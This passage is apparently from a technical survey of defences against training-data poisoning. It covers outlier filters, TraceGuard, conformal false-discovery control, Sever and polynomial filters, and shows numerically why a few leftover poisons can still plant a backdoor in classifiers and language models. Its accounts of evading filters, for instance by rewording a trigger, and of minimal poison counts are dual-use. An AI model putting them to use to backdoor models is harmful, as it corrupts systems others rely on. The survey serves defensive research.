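Masking can hide a whole cluster of poisons. Suppose a defender flags any point more than 4.41 standard deviations from the average in a given direction. With 5,000 clean Gaussian points, this rule has a 95% chance of flagging nothing. If 250 of the 5,000 points are instead poisons, all at the same location a distance D from the clean mean in that direction, they are 0.95D from the overall average. But they also raise the standard deviation to at least √(0.05 × 0.95) × D, or 0.218D. The poisons are therefore at most 4.36 standard deviations from the average, and the rule misses them all, however large D is.

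In 1999, Becker and Gather introduced the term "masking breakdown point" for the smallest share of outliers that can hide even an arbitrarily extreme one. For this rule it is about 4.9%, or 245 of the 5,000 images. In simulations in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was also worse when the outliers were tightly clustered.

Measuring distances with robust estimates of the clean mean and variance solves this problem, because a distant cluster can no longer inflate the estimated variance. An accurate estimate does help to find the poison here.

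Swamping can occur when contaminated points pull a fitted model towards themselves. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes how this makes ordinary observations look anomalous in a regression. In the 2015 simulations, swamping also occurred in tests that judge a block of extreme points together, because even one very large outlier could make such a test reject the entire block.

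A fixed removal budget discards clean points even when the data contains no outliers. If the clean scores come from a Gaussian, deleting the most extreme 7.5% removes every image more than 1.78 standard deviations from the mean. Nearly all of these images fall well within the 4.41 cutoff.

### Letting the data set the amount

A fixed budget also requires the defender to guess ε. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image–text pairs that uses the data to set how much to delete. It turns each image and each text into a vector with existing encoders, so the defender does not have to train a model on the suspect data first.

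TraceGuard computes six features for each image-text pair. Some compare neighbourhoods, for example whether similar images come with similar texts. Others measure how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting it makes the text fit better with the texts of nearby images. The filter combines the features into five rankings and counts how many have the pair in the top 10%.

TraceGuard then sets how many pairs to select from the top of one ranking. For a candidate share p of the data, let c be the average count among the selected pairs minus the average among the rest. TraceGuard uses the p that maximises p(c − 2) among shares where c is at least 1. If none qualifies, it uses the smallest share it tested. It may then replace the selection with a more distinctive one, such as all pairs that contain a suspicious phrase.

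Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. VDC, which had the next-highest average, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean pairs. The results varied much more when Li and colleagues changed the conditions.

| Data | Poison removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 configurations | 98.4% | 5.4% |
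| BadCLIP++ attack, four poison rates below 5% | 0% | just over 10% |
| TokenSwap attack, 25% poison | 100% | 33.3% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, reworded to evade the filter | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| One source, no poison | none present | 5–10% |
| Mixed sources, no poison | none present | 20% |

On BadCLIP++, the filter deleted a tenth of the data at each of the four low poison rates but removed none of the poison. It did remove all of that attack's poison in the main comparison, where the published figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. Its success must therefore depend on more than the poison rate, perhaps on which clean pairs are in the collection. On TokenSwap, it removed all the poison by deleting half the data, including a third of the clean pairs.

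The adversary can make a filter miss more poison and discard more clean data at the same time. With the original wording, TraceGuard caught all the Text-Guided Backdoor poison and removed 5.3% of the clean pairs. When the adversary used two alternative phrasings, TraceGuard missed most of the poison and removed nearly twice as many clean pairs.

In tests without poison, Li and colleagues mixed equal numbers of pairs from four sources. The filter removed 5.7% of the pairs from one source but 41.4% of those from CC3M, a collection of web images and captions. It removed only 5% of CC3M when applied to that source alone, so a pair that is ordinary within its own source can look suspicious in a mixture.

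The choice of encoder also affects how many clean pairs TraceGuard removes. Against an attack called Shadowcast, it caught all the poison with both of two encoders, but removed 7.4% of the clean pairs with one and 49.9% with the other.

Removing poisoned data can lower a model's accuracy even when no clean data is discarded. With Shadowcast, accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 90.2% to 72.0% after filtering. When Li and colleagues deleted only the detected poison and kept every clean pair, accuracy still fell, to 69.7%, apparently because the model had learned something useful from the poisoned examples.

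### Limiting the share of false removals

Other methods put a limit on how many of the deleted images are clean. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with a set of n reference images known to be clean, and a score that is higher for more unusual images. (They use the opposite sign, which makes no difference.) The reference images must not have been used to build the score. The p-value of a new image is

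p = (1 + number of reference images that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

A clean image is equally likely to have any rank among the reference images, so the chance that its p-value is at most t is no more than t. This holds for any score and does not require Gaussian data.

Among thousands of images, some clean ones will have small p-values by chance. The defender therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the m p-values is at most αk/m, then flags the k images with the smallest p-values. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged images that are clean, counted as zero if nothing is flagged.

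The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same reference set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this dependence the main challenge. Bates and colleagues prove that it is harmless, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of tested images that are clean.

For the 5,000 birds with α = 0.10, the limit is 9.5%. By comparison, at least a third of the images the 1.5ε rule deletes are clean. If the dataset contains no poison, every flag is false, so the procedure is guaranteed to flag nothing at least 90% of the time. TraceGuard removed at least 5% of every poison-free collection.

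Controlling the false discovery rate does not guarantee any level of recall, the share of poison caught. A procedure that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero but catches no poison. If poisoned images have the same scores as clean ones, their p-values are similar too, and nearly all of them stay in the training data.

A small reference set also limits recall, because no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 reference images, the procedure must flag at least 50 of the 5,000 birds or none. With 100, the minimum rises to 496, almost twice the number of poisons. The procedure would need 49,999 reference images to be able to flag only one image.

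The limit on false discoveries also holds only on average over possible reference sets, and a defender has just one. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of reference sets, but with 1,000 reference images the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The procedure would then have to flag at least 230 birds at once to flag any.

The guarantee also does not protect subgroups. If the procedure flags 200 images and 19 are clean, all 19 could be ostriches. This is more likely if the reference set contains no ostriches, but then the guarantee no longer holds, because the reference images do not represent the clean data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect the same problem in defences that rely on small clean sets, because those sets are unlikely to contain enough minority examples.

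Backdoor defences that use representations usually take them from a network trained on the suspect images. That network may represent its training images differently from new reference images, even when both are clean, which would make the p-values invalid.

### When the reference data is contaminated

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study outlier detection when some reference points are themselves outliers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference images are poisoned, and the defender flags any image with a p-value of at most 0.02. Their bound implies that a clean image has at most a 2.1% chance of being flagged, whatever scores the poisoned reference images have. The bound assumes that these poisoned images are independent draws from one distribution, and it applies to a single test, not to the false discovery rate.

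The greater damage is to recall. If the 50 reference poisons all score higher than every clean image, a new poison drawn from the same distribution is flagged only if at most 19 of those 50 score at least as high, which has a probability of 20/51, or 39%. With a clean reference set, the defender would always catch it. Bashari and colleagues found that detection was similarly overcautious on nine real datasets.

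Deleting the highest-scoring reference images as a precaution also removes the clean ones that show how unusual a clean image can be. If all 1,000 reference images are clean and the defender deletes the top 50, the chance of flagging a new clean image rises from 2% to 6.9%. For the same reason, a training set that has already been filtered makes a poor reference set.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the highest-scoring reference images, perhaps 50, and delete only confirmed outliers. This would work for aeroplanes labelled "bird", but it is less reliable for poisoned images with correct labels and barely visible changes. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images.

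Han and colleagues' method uses a small set of verified examples, both poisoned and clean, and flags training images that resemble the poison. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons from an attack that uses no trigger, it caught at least 480. It discarded less than 2% of the training set in total, so fewer than 520 of the discarded images were clean. They found that the distribution of the verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

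## What does filtering promise about a model's accuracy on clean inputs?

A defender removes poison in order to train a better model, but the filter theorems so far concern means and kept points. Gradients connect the two. A model usually learns by taking many small steps that lower its average loss on the training examples, and each step follows an average of vectors, one per example. A robust estimate of that average limits how far poison can push the model. Under some assumptions it also limits the clean risk. (*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* takes another route and bounds the loss of linear models trained behind a fixed outlier rule.)

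### How a gradient error becomes a loss

F(w) is the clean risk of a model with parameters w. Its gradient, ∇F(w), points in the direction of F's fastest increase and equals the mean of the loss gradients on individual clean examples. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the average gradient over the training set. If the gradients of the 250 poisons all differ from the clean average by the same vector of length 100, they shift the training average by 5. Near the end of training, the clean average is close to zero, so a shift of this size would determine the model's final parameters.

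*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) therefore replaces the plain average of the gradients with a robust estimate at every step. The estimate has to be accurate at every w that training might reach, because each example's gradient changes with w. A lemma in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) bounds the excess loss if deleting a small share of the clean data barely moves the mean gradient, a condition that must also hold at every w.

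The cost of a gradient error depends on the shape of F. Suppose F is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction with curvature at least ξ (xi), and let w* be the parameters with the lowest clean risk. If training ends at a point w where ∇F(w) has length at most τ, then

‖w − w*‖ ≤ τ/ξ and F(w) − F(w*) ≤ τ²/(2ξ).

To see why, let D be the distance between w and w*. Strong convexity limits the excess loss to τD − ξD²/2, which is at most τ²/(2ξ). The excess loss is also at least ξD²/2, because w* minimizes the loss. Together, these bounds imply that D is at most τ/ξ.

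Suppose a linear regression has two independent Gaussian features with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.1. The loss is half the squared error, and the labels contain noise of variance 1, so even the best model has a clean risk of 0.5. The curvature of F along each feature equals that feature's variance, so ξ = 0.1.

Suppose a filter stops because the gradients' largest variance is at most 2, leaving all 250 poisoned examples among the 5,000. By the stopping-rule inequality, the poison shifts the average gradient by at most √(2 × 0.05/0.95), or 0.324. Assuming the clean examples' average gradient is exact, this shift is the whole error.

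| Direction of the gradient error | Parameter error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| First feature (variance 1) | 0.324 | 0.053 |
| Second feature (variance 0.1) | 3.24 | 0.53 |

The same gradient error raises the clean risk ten times as much along the second feature, because the loss is so flat in that direction that a small error moves the parameters a long way. The clean risk more than doubles as a result.

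When F is strongly convex, the excess loss grows with the square of the gradient error τ, and so in proportion to ε. If F is convex but not strongly convex, the best general limit on the excess loss is τD, where D is the maximum distance between the parameters and w*. With the same gradient error and D = 10, this limit is 3.24, and it grows with √ε.

### Sever: train, filter, retrain

Running a robust estimator at every training step is slow. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed filtering only after training has converged. They had noticed that few rounds of filtering remove any points, and that a round of filtering costs more than a step of gradient descent. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

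1. Train the model on the current examples until small changes to w can hardly lower the average loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Run one round of the randomised filter on these vectors, with a single random cutoff for all the examples.
4. If the filter deletes nothing, return the model. Otherwise go back to step 1.

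When the algorithm stops, training has converged, so the average gradient over the kept examples is close to zero. The variance of the gradients is also low, so by the certificate lemma their average is close to the clean gradient, which must then be close to zero too. If the variance is still high, the filter deletes at least as many poisons as clean examples on average, and the next round starts from a cleaner dataset.

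The theorem assumes that, at every permitted w, the gradients of the clean examples left after the adversary's changes have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of ∇F(w). With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a point at which F does not fall faster than γ + O(σ√ε) in any direction, where γ measures how precisely the training algorithm converges. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters. It limits the excess loss to order (σ√ε + γ)R if F is convex and the permitted parameters have length at most R, and to order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ if F is ξ-strongly convex.

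A fixed σ works poorly for some models. In the regression example, moving the parameters 3.24 along the second feature increases the model's errors, which raises the clean gradients' variance along the first feature from 1 to 2.05. The appendix to *Sever* lets σ grow with the distance from w*. It recovers the strongly convex bound by running the algorithm repeatedly on smaller regions, as long as ξ is large enough compared with √ε.

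Like the proofs for other randomised filters, the proof tracks the number of clean examples lost plus the number of poisons left. This count starts at no more than 250, and with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 2,500. However, the proof can only show that the count does not rise on average while at least two-thirds of the dataset remains. With these constants, that much data is only certain to remain when ε is at most 1/33, or about 3%. At ε = 0.05, the same argument gives an 82% probability that the count stays below 1,417, which keeps two-thirds of the data. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis attach the same condition to their filter, so the limit of 2,250 clean deletions given earlier strictly needs ε to be at most 1/30.

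We can also work out the constant hidden in O(σ√ε) from the proof, which uses a stopping threshold of 12σ². With 250 poisons left and a count below 1,417, the poison shifts the average gradient by at most 0.92σ and the lost clean examples shift it by at most 0.57σ. The second assumption allows another 0.22σ, for a total of about 1.7σ. In the regression example, even with σ fixed at 1, this permits an excess loss of nearly 15 when the best possible clean risk is 0.5. The theorem shows that the damage does not grow with dimension, but the bound from its proof is too large to be useful at 5% poison.

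### Sever's experiments

In 2018, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of the filter than the one in the theorem. It deleted a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round, for a fixed number of rounds, with no stopping threshold. They also chose the regularisation strength using uncorrupted data, which a real defender would not have.

The regression experiment on Sever used a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training examples and 410 features, and poison designed to push the model towards always predicting zero. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error on test data was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 for a model trained without poison. Most of the other defences did worse than deleting nothing, because they removed mainly clean examples and so gave the remaining poison more influence.

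The classification experiments used support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron. Without poison, the classifier mislabelled 3% of test emails.

| Poison added | Sever, worst attack | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.34% error | 13.43–20.48% error |
| 3%, two rounds | 13.53% error | higher than Sever |
| 3%, three rounds, on the six attacks that had done best | at most 7.4% error | not reported |

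The third round helped because the classifier's loss is zero on any example it labels correctly by a wide enough margin. After the first round of training, some poisons had zero loss, so their gradients were zero and their scores were low. Once the filter had deleted other poisons and the classifier had changed, it mislabeled these hidden poisons, and they scored highly. This is another form of masking, in which one poison hides another by changing the model rather than by inflating the variance.

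The theorem still holds when the filter misses a poisoned example whose gradient is zero. Such an example has no effect on the average gradient at the trained parameters, so the clean gradient can be close to zero there whether or not the filter removes the example. Similarly, a network that has fully learned a backdoor gives the adversary's label to the poisoned images with high confidence, so their gradients are small and a gradient filter is unlikely to remove them.

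### The guarantee covers what the filter examined

Low variance in one set of vectors does not imply low variance in another. In the regression example, the gradient for an example with features x and label y is x(w·x − y). A poisoned example with ordinary features and a label of one million has an enormous gradient, but a filter that uses only x cannot distinguish it from clean data.

The same is true in the last layer of an image classifier. For an image labelled "bird", the gradient for the weights of the "bird" output is (p − 1)h, where h is the image's representation and p is the probability the network gives to "bird". Two images with the same representation have the same p. If p is 0.99 and one image is labelled "bird" and the other "aeroplane", their gradients for those weights have lengths 0.01‖h‖ and 0.99‖h‖ respectively. A filter on representations gives both images the same score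 unless it also uses their labels.

Rohatgi and Syrgkanis found that even filtering the quantity of interest may not be enough. They fit a model by choosing w so that the average of some vectors g(w) is zero. Their algorithm searches for w by minimising the squared length of that average. The gradient of the squared length is a product of the average and its derivative, so poison that corrupts the derivative can make the gradient zero and stop the search while the average is still large. To prevent this, they run a second filter on the derivatives, in the direction of the current average. Similarly, each step of Newton's method uses both the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives, so *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) estimates both robustly.

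Retraining a deep network adds another difficulty because the new network computes its own representations. Tran and colleagues filtered the representations from one network and then trained a second network on the remaining images. Poison that had little variance in the first network's representations may have a lot in the second's. Sever deals with this change by recomputing the gradients after each round of training.

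### Filtering the inputs of a regression

Filtering features can give a guarantee if the loss function limits the rest of the gradient. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, combined the Huber loss with a filter that deals with extreme values of the features x, which statisticians call covariates. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an example's gradient is x multiplied by an error capped at a chosen value, which limits the effect of extreme labels.

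Neither the filter nor the cap is enough alone. Suppose the clean labels follow y = x plus noise, x is a single Gaussian feature with variance 1, and the cap is 1. One poisoned example at x = 10,000 and y = 0 pulls the slope towards zero with a force of 10,000. The other 4,999 examples can pull back with a combined force of only about 4,000, the sum of their |x|, so the fitted slope is almost exactly 0 instead of 1. But this example raises the variance of x to about 20,000, so a filter would easily find it. A poisoned example at x = 1 with a label of one million would pass the filter, but the cap limits its pull to 1.

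Pensia and colleagues assume that the clean features have mean zero, so they use the subset the filter keeps rather than its estimate of the mean. The theorem they use guarantees, with high probability, that the kept set is stable even if some of it is poison. They need only the weaker property that, for every subset containing a share 1 − ε of the kept points, the average of (v·x)² lies between two positive constants L and U in every direction v.

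Pensia and colleagues' proof for uncorrupted labels has the same two parts as the strongly convex example. The upper limit U and the cap on errors keep the average gradient small at the true parameters. The lower limit L ensures that the loss curves upwards around those parameters, because most examples have errors below the cap. Together, the small gradient and the curvature limit the distance between the fitted and true parameters. The same paper extends the argument to poisoned features and labels. The part of the error caused by poison scales as shown below, in units of the noise's standard deviation.

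| Assumption on the clean features | Order of the error from poison | At ε = 0.05, with the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.106 |
| Unknown covariance between ½ and 2 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | √ε | 0.224 |

These rates also require the noise to be independent of the features. Pensia and colleagues note that earlier methods based on robust gradients achieve worse rates for linear regression, so a filter designed for the model can be more accurate than a general one.

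### Classification with polynomial filters

Classification needs a different argument because the aim is to limit the share of clean inputs that the model mislabels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit for two-label problems under the strong contamination model in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*. With high probability, their classifier mislabels at most a share 2ε + κ of clean inputs, where ε is the contamination fraction and κ (kappa) is an extra error that the defender chooses. For the running example, treated as a two-label problem, the limit is 10% plus κ.

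The theorem assumes that a low-degree polynomial in the input's d coordinates can approximate the true labels, written as +1 and −1, on the clean distribution. This assumption covers intersections of halfspaces (a halfspace is all points on one side of a flat boundary), regions defined by the sign of a polynomial, convex sets, monotone functions and logical circuits of small depth.

The clean inputs must also come from a known distribution that is hypercontractive, meaning that if a low-degree polynomial of the inputs is small on average, its higher moments cannot be very large. Gaussians and uniformly random strings of ±1 qualify. The defender also needs a reference sample of unlabelled clean inputs from this distribution.

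The filter considers all polynomials up to a certain degree that have a small average absolute value on the reference sample. It finds the one with the largest total over the training set and stops if that total is small. Otherwise, it finds a cutoff beyond which the training set contains more than R times as many points as expected from the reference sample, and deletes the points beyond it. The basic filter for Gaussian data also deletes points beyond a cutoff, but it takes the expected number from a formula instead of a reference sample. The variance filter uses only one kind of polynomial, the squared distance along a direction.

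After filtering, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. Without the filter, a single poisoned point far from the origin could ruin this fit, because a polynomial can take arbitrarily large values there.

Klivans and colleagues say that the kept set "might still contain many outliers". Let p be the polynomial that approximates the true labels. On clean inputs p² is close to 1, so p² − 1 is close to zero on average, and the filter ensures that its total over the kept set is also small. So very few of the remaining poisoned points can have a large |p|. The others may have the wrong label, but each adds only a limited amount to the error of the fit.

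The proof shows how little the result depends on removing poison. With R = 2, the filter deletes at most one clean example for every poison, plus a small allowance. Apart from terms in κ, the number of clean training examples that the classifier mislabels is at most the sum of

- the poisons that remain,
- the clean examples that the filter deleted, which number no more than the deleted poisons, and
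- the clean examples that the adversary deleted.

The first two add up to at most 250, and the third is also at most 250, so the limit is 500 out of 5,000. This limit is the same whether the filter removes all of the poisoned data or none of it.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could reach this accuracy without the filter. As Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, it could pick the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the contaminated training set. The true rule makes at most 250 mistakes there, so the chosen classifier does too. Even if all of these fall on clean examples, and it also mislabels all 250 examples that the adversary deleted, the total is again 500. But finding this classifier is NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers. Practical algorithms minimise a smoother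 loss instead, which means a single poisoned example can count for much more than one mistake, but filtering makes an efficient algorithm nearly as safe as the exhaustive search.

The 2025 paper also covers adversaries who only add examples, even if they add more than the clean dataset contains. The error limit is then κ plus the ratio of the best classifier's mistakes on the whole training set to the number of clean examples. If an adversary adds 250 poisons to 4,750 clean examples and the true rule mislabels only the poisons, that ratio is 250/4,750, or 5.3%. The result needs a stronger assumption, that two low-degree polynomials lie just above and just below the true labels everywhere. It fails for monotone functions, which would need exponentially many examples.

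### Results since late 2025

No fixed classifier can guarantee an error below 2ε in general, but one that chooses some labels at random can. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 clean training images are copies of one picture, which also makes up 10% of the clean distribution. The adversary replaces 250 of the copies with the same picture under the opposite label. The training set now has 250 copies with each label, and nothing in it shows which label is correct. A classifier that always gives the picture the same label may be wrong on 10% of clean inputs, but one that tosses a coin each time is wrong on 5% on average, whichever label is correct.

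The 2026 paper extends this to an efficient algorithm with an error of ε + κ, under the same assumptions about polynomials and the clean distribution. It builds on a method by Blanc that calculates, for every candidate rule, how much poison the adversary would have needed to produce the observed data if that rule were the true one. The method then looks for a randomised classifier that disagrees with each candidate by no more than that amount plus κ. Since the true rule required only a share ε of poison, the classifier's real error is at most ε + κ. Blanc's search was inefficient, and the new algorithm replaces it with a sequence of updates to a probability distribution over the candidates.

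The new algorithm is also faster on paper. In the table, Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| Class of rules | Clean inputs | Time for error 2ε + κ (2025) | Time for error ε + κ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform ±1 | d^Õ(log k/κ⁸) | d^Õ(log k/κ²) |
| Sign of a degree-q polynomial | Gaussian | d^Õ(q²/κ⁸) | d^Õ(q²/κ²) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform ±1 | d^Õ(√d/κ⁸) | d^Õ(√d/κ) |

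At κ = 0.1, the factor 1/κ⁸ in the exponent is 100 million and 1/κ² is 100. With the constants set to 1, even the smaller exponent gives about 10^180 steps for 64 coordinates. These algorithms count as efficient because their running time is polynomial in d for a fixed κ and a simple class.

Some of this computation may be unavoidable for filters that rely on high moments. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) shows that, for one family of methods, certifying the kept data sometimes requires high-degree polynomials. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) avoids the large exponents but allows a larger error. Its algorithm learns a single halfspace over ±1 inputs in time polynomial in d and 1/κ, with an error limit of κ plus a power of ε. If that power were one half, 5% poison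 would allow an error of about 22% plus κ.

A related filter works on test inputs instead of training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) lets a classifier decline to answer on inputs that look unlike its training data, and limits both its errors on the inputs it answers and how often it rejects ordinary inputs. The filter weights each polynomial by the classifier's predictions, because comparing the inputs alone would have required stronger assumptions. It assumes the training data are trustworthy, so it does not replace a filter for poison.

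### Networks as defenders train them

Of the results in this section, only Sever's theorem formally applies to neural networks, because it does not require a convex loss. But without convexity it guarantees only that small changes to w cannot reduce the clean risk quickly, which implies little about accuracy. For example, a network whose last hidden layer outputs zero for every image predicts the same label for every image, so its accuracy is 10% if there are ten equally common labels. If its output biases match the label frequencies, the gradient of the clean risk is exactly zero, so the network still satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

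The theorem's assumptions are also hard to meet. The sample size must be at least of order d/ε, where d is now the number of parameters. With 5,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and every constant set to 1, that allows 250 parameters, while even a small ResNet has hundreds of thousands. A large network can also fit all of its training examples almost perfectly. Their average gradient is then close to zero, but the gradient of the clean risk may not be, which would violate the assumption that the two agree at every w. *Sever* describes the method as suitable for neural networks, but its experiments all used linear models.

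A defender can come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions by freezing a network trained on trustworthy data and training only a new last layer on the suspect images. The representations stay fixed, and the usual cross-entropy loss is convex in the last layer's weights. The factor p − 1 in the gradient is never larger than 1 in size, so it acts like the cap in the Huber loss. With 64 features and ten labels, the layer has d = 640 weights, so d/ε is 12,800 at ε = 0.05, well below CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

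The guarantee is weak even here. For two-label classification with this kind of loss, *Sever* proves that the excess loss is at most of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, assuming that few inputs lie near any flat boundary. At ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.47 if the constant is 1, while a model that gives both labels equal probability has a total loss of 0.69.

No theorem discussed here explains why the networks that Tran and colleagues retrained after filtering stayed so accurate on clean images.

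## Why can a few remaining poisons still plant a backdoor?

A backdoor can survive a filter that removes nearly all the poison. The model learns how to respond to the trigger only from examples that contain it. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them may do little to weaken the backdoor. A guarantee about clean risk doesn't rule out a backdoor, because clean risk leaves out triggered inputs.

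### What clean risk leaves out

For the bird images, clean risk averages over ordinary photographs, which almost never contain the adversary's trigger, an altered pixel. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on every photograph without the trigger, but when a photograph of an aeroplane carries it, one still answers "aeroplane" and the other always answers "bird". Their clean risks are the same, but their attack success rates are 0% and 100%.

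If the trigger appears by chance in a share q of clean inputs, a backdoor can raise the clean error by at most q. For a trigger that appears in one photograph in 10,000, that is at most 0.01 percentage points. The polynomial filter from Klivans and colleagues guarantees a clean error of at most about 10% at ε = 0.05, which is a thousand times larger. A tighter guarantee would not rule out a backdoor, because if q is zero, even a classifier with no clean error can have a perfect one.

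Experiments show the same gap. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Attack success was at least 96.7% in every backdoor test, while clean accuracy on the digits never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. With 5% poison, logistic regression's clean accuracy on the digits changed by 0.05 points, and attack success was 98.6%. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so it is among the models whose clean risk Sever's theorem limits most directly.

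Language models behave similarly. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the backdoored model with the original on eight standard benchmarks. No score changed by more than one percentage point.

### A regression with one trigger feature

Ridge regression shows why a few poisons can be enough to plant a backdoor. It fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which is λ times the sum of squared weights.

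Suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. There are k poisons that carry it, and no clean example does. The adversary wants the trigger to shift the prediction by a, and labels the poisons accordingly. Hold the other weights fixed and let w be the trigger feature's weight. Since the feature is zero in every clean example, the clean errors don't depend on w. The only terms that do are

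k(a − w)² + λw².

The minimum is where k(a − w) = λw, which gives

w = ka/(k + λ).

This formula does not include the dataset's size. With λ = 1, a single poison achieves half the shift, ten achieve 91% and 250 achieve 99.6%. A filter that removed 240 of the 250 poisons would therefore reduce the trigger's effect by less than a tenth.

Poisons have much less effect on an ordinary feature than on the trigger, because clean examples with the ordinary feature counteract them. If m clean examples also have the feature and their labels require no shift, the weight becomes ka/(k + m + λ). For a feature that all 4,750 clean birds share, 250 poisons produce 5% of the shift and ten produce 0.2%.

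If the penalty grows with the dataset, the shift depends on the poison's share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Many training methods work this way because they minimise the average error plus a fixed penalty, which is the same as minimising the total error with λ proportional to the number of examples n. The table gives the fraction of the shift achieved under each rule.

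| Training examples | 10 poisons, λ = 1 | 250 poisons, λ = 1 | 10 poisons, λ = 0.01n | 250 poisons, λ = 0.01n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91% | 99.6% | 17% | 83% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 99.6% | 2% | 33% |
| 500,000 | 91% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 5% |

Holding the other weights fixed makes little difference here. Suppose the poisons are aeroplanes and the training set also contains 5,000 clean, correctly labelled aeroplanes. If the "aeroplane" weight can change too, ten poisons at λ = 1 still give the trigger a weight of 0.909a, and predictions for clean aeroplanes shift by only about 0.0002a.

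The bound τ/ξ on parameter error from the previous section fails for the same reason. It requires the clean risk to curve upwards in every direction, but the trigger feature is always zero in clean data, so changing w does not change the clean risk.

The example also shows numerically how a gradient filter can miss a well-learned backdoor. After training, each of k poisons has a remaining error of λa/(k + λ). At λ = 1, this error falls from 0.09a with ten poisons to 0.004a with 250.

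### Learned features and stronger triggers

A neural network does not start with a feature that detects the trigger, so it must learn one from the poison. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies this with a single quadratic neuron trained on two Gaussian classes. As the poison's share of the training data shrinks, a successful attack needs a stronger trigger. With feature learning, the required strength grows only as one over the fourth root of that share, rather than one over the square root, and clean accuracy is unaffected.

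If the clean data grows twentyfold while the number of poisons stays the same, the trigger must therefore be 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.1 times as strong with it. The paper offers this as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts seen in large language models. The mechanism explains only part of the effect, because the required strength still rises with the amount of clean data. The analysis also doesn't cover finite training samples or networks with general hidden layers.

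In the ridge example, more poison always gives the trigger a larger weight. But *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* finds that in ridge regression on high-dimensional data, a larger share of poison can strengthen the model's response to a faint trigger and weaken its response to a strong one. In both cases, the model relies less on the genuine signal, so a larger attack is more likely to affect clean accuracy.

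### How many poisons were enough for image classifiers

Hayase and colleagues measured how attack success depends on the number of poisons. The table shows their results for trucks labelled as deer, with one altered pixel as the trigger. They retrained the network after each defence. The numbers in brackets show how many poisons the defence left in the data.

| Poisons added | Attack success, no defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
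|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% (29 left) | 0% (none left) |
| 250 | 89% | 88% (147 left) | 0.1% (1 left) |
| 125 | 63% | 83% (125 left) | 0% (3 left) |
| 62 | 33% | 52% (62 left) | 0% (3 left) |
| 31 | 7.5% | 2.3% (31 left) | 0% (1 left) |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.1% (15 left) | 0% (15 left) |

Hayase and colleagues say that this attack becomes ineffective at around 64 poisons, but a backdoor that works on a third of triggered images could still be useful to an adversary. The number needed also varied with the attack. With 62 poisons, success ranged from 1% to 86% across the eight attacks they tested, and with 15 it never exceeded 2%.

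Surprisingly, the spectral defence increased attack success by about 20 percentage points in the rows for 125 and 62 poisons. It had removed only clean images, and Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to this loss. But with 125 poisons, deleting 187 clean images raises the poisoned share of the label's images only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Random variation between training runs may explain much of the increase. In a three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the same defence again removed only clean images, but attack success fell from 62% to 35%. These results suggest that a filter can delete nearly 200 images without weakening a backdoor, but they don't establish that deleting clean data strengthens one.

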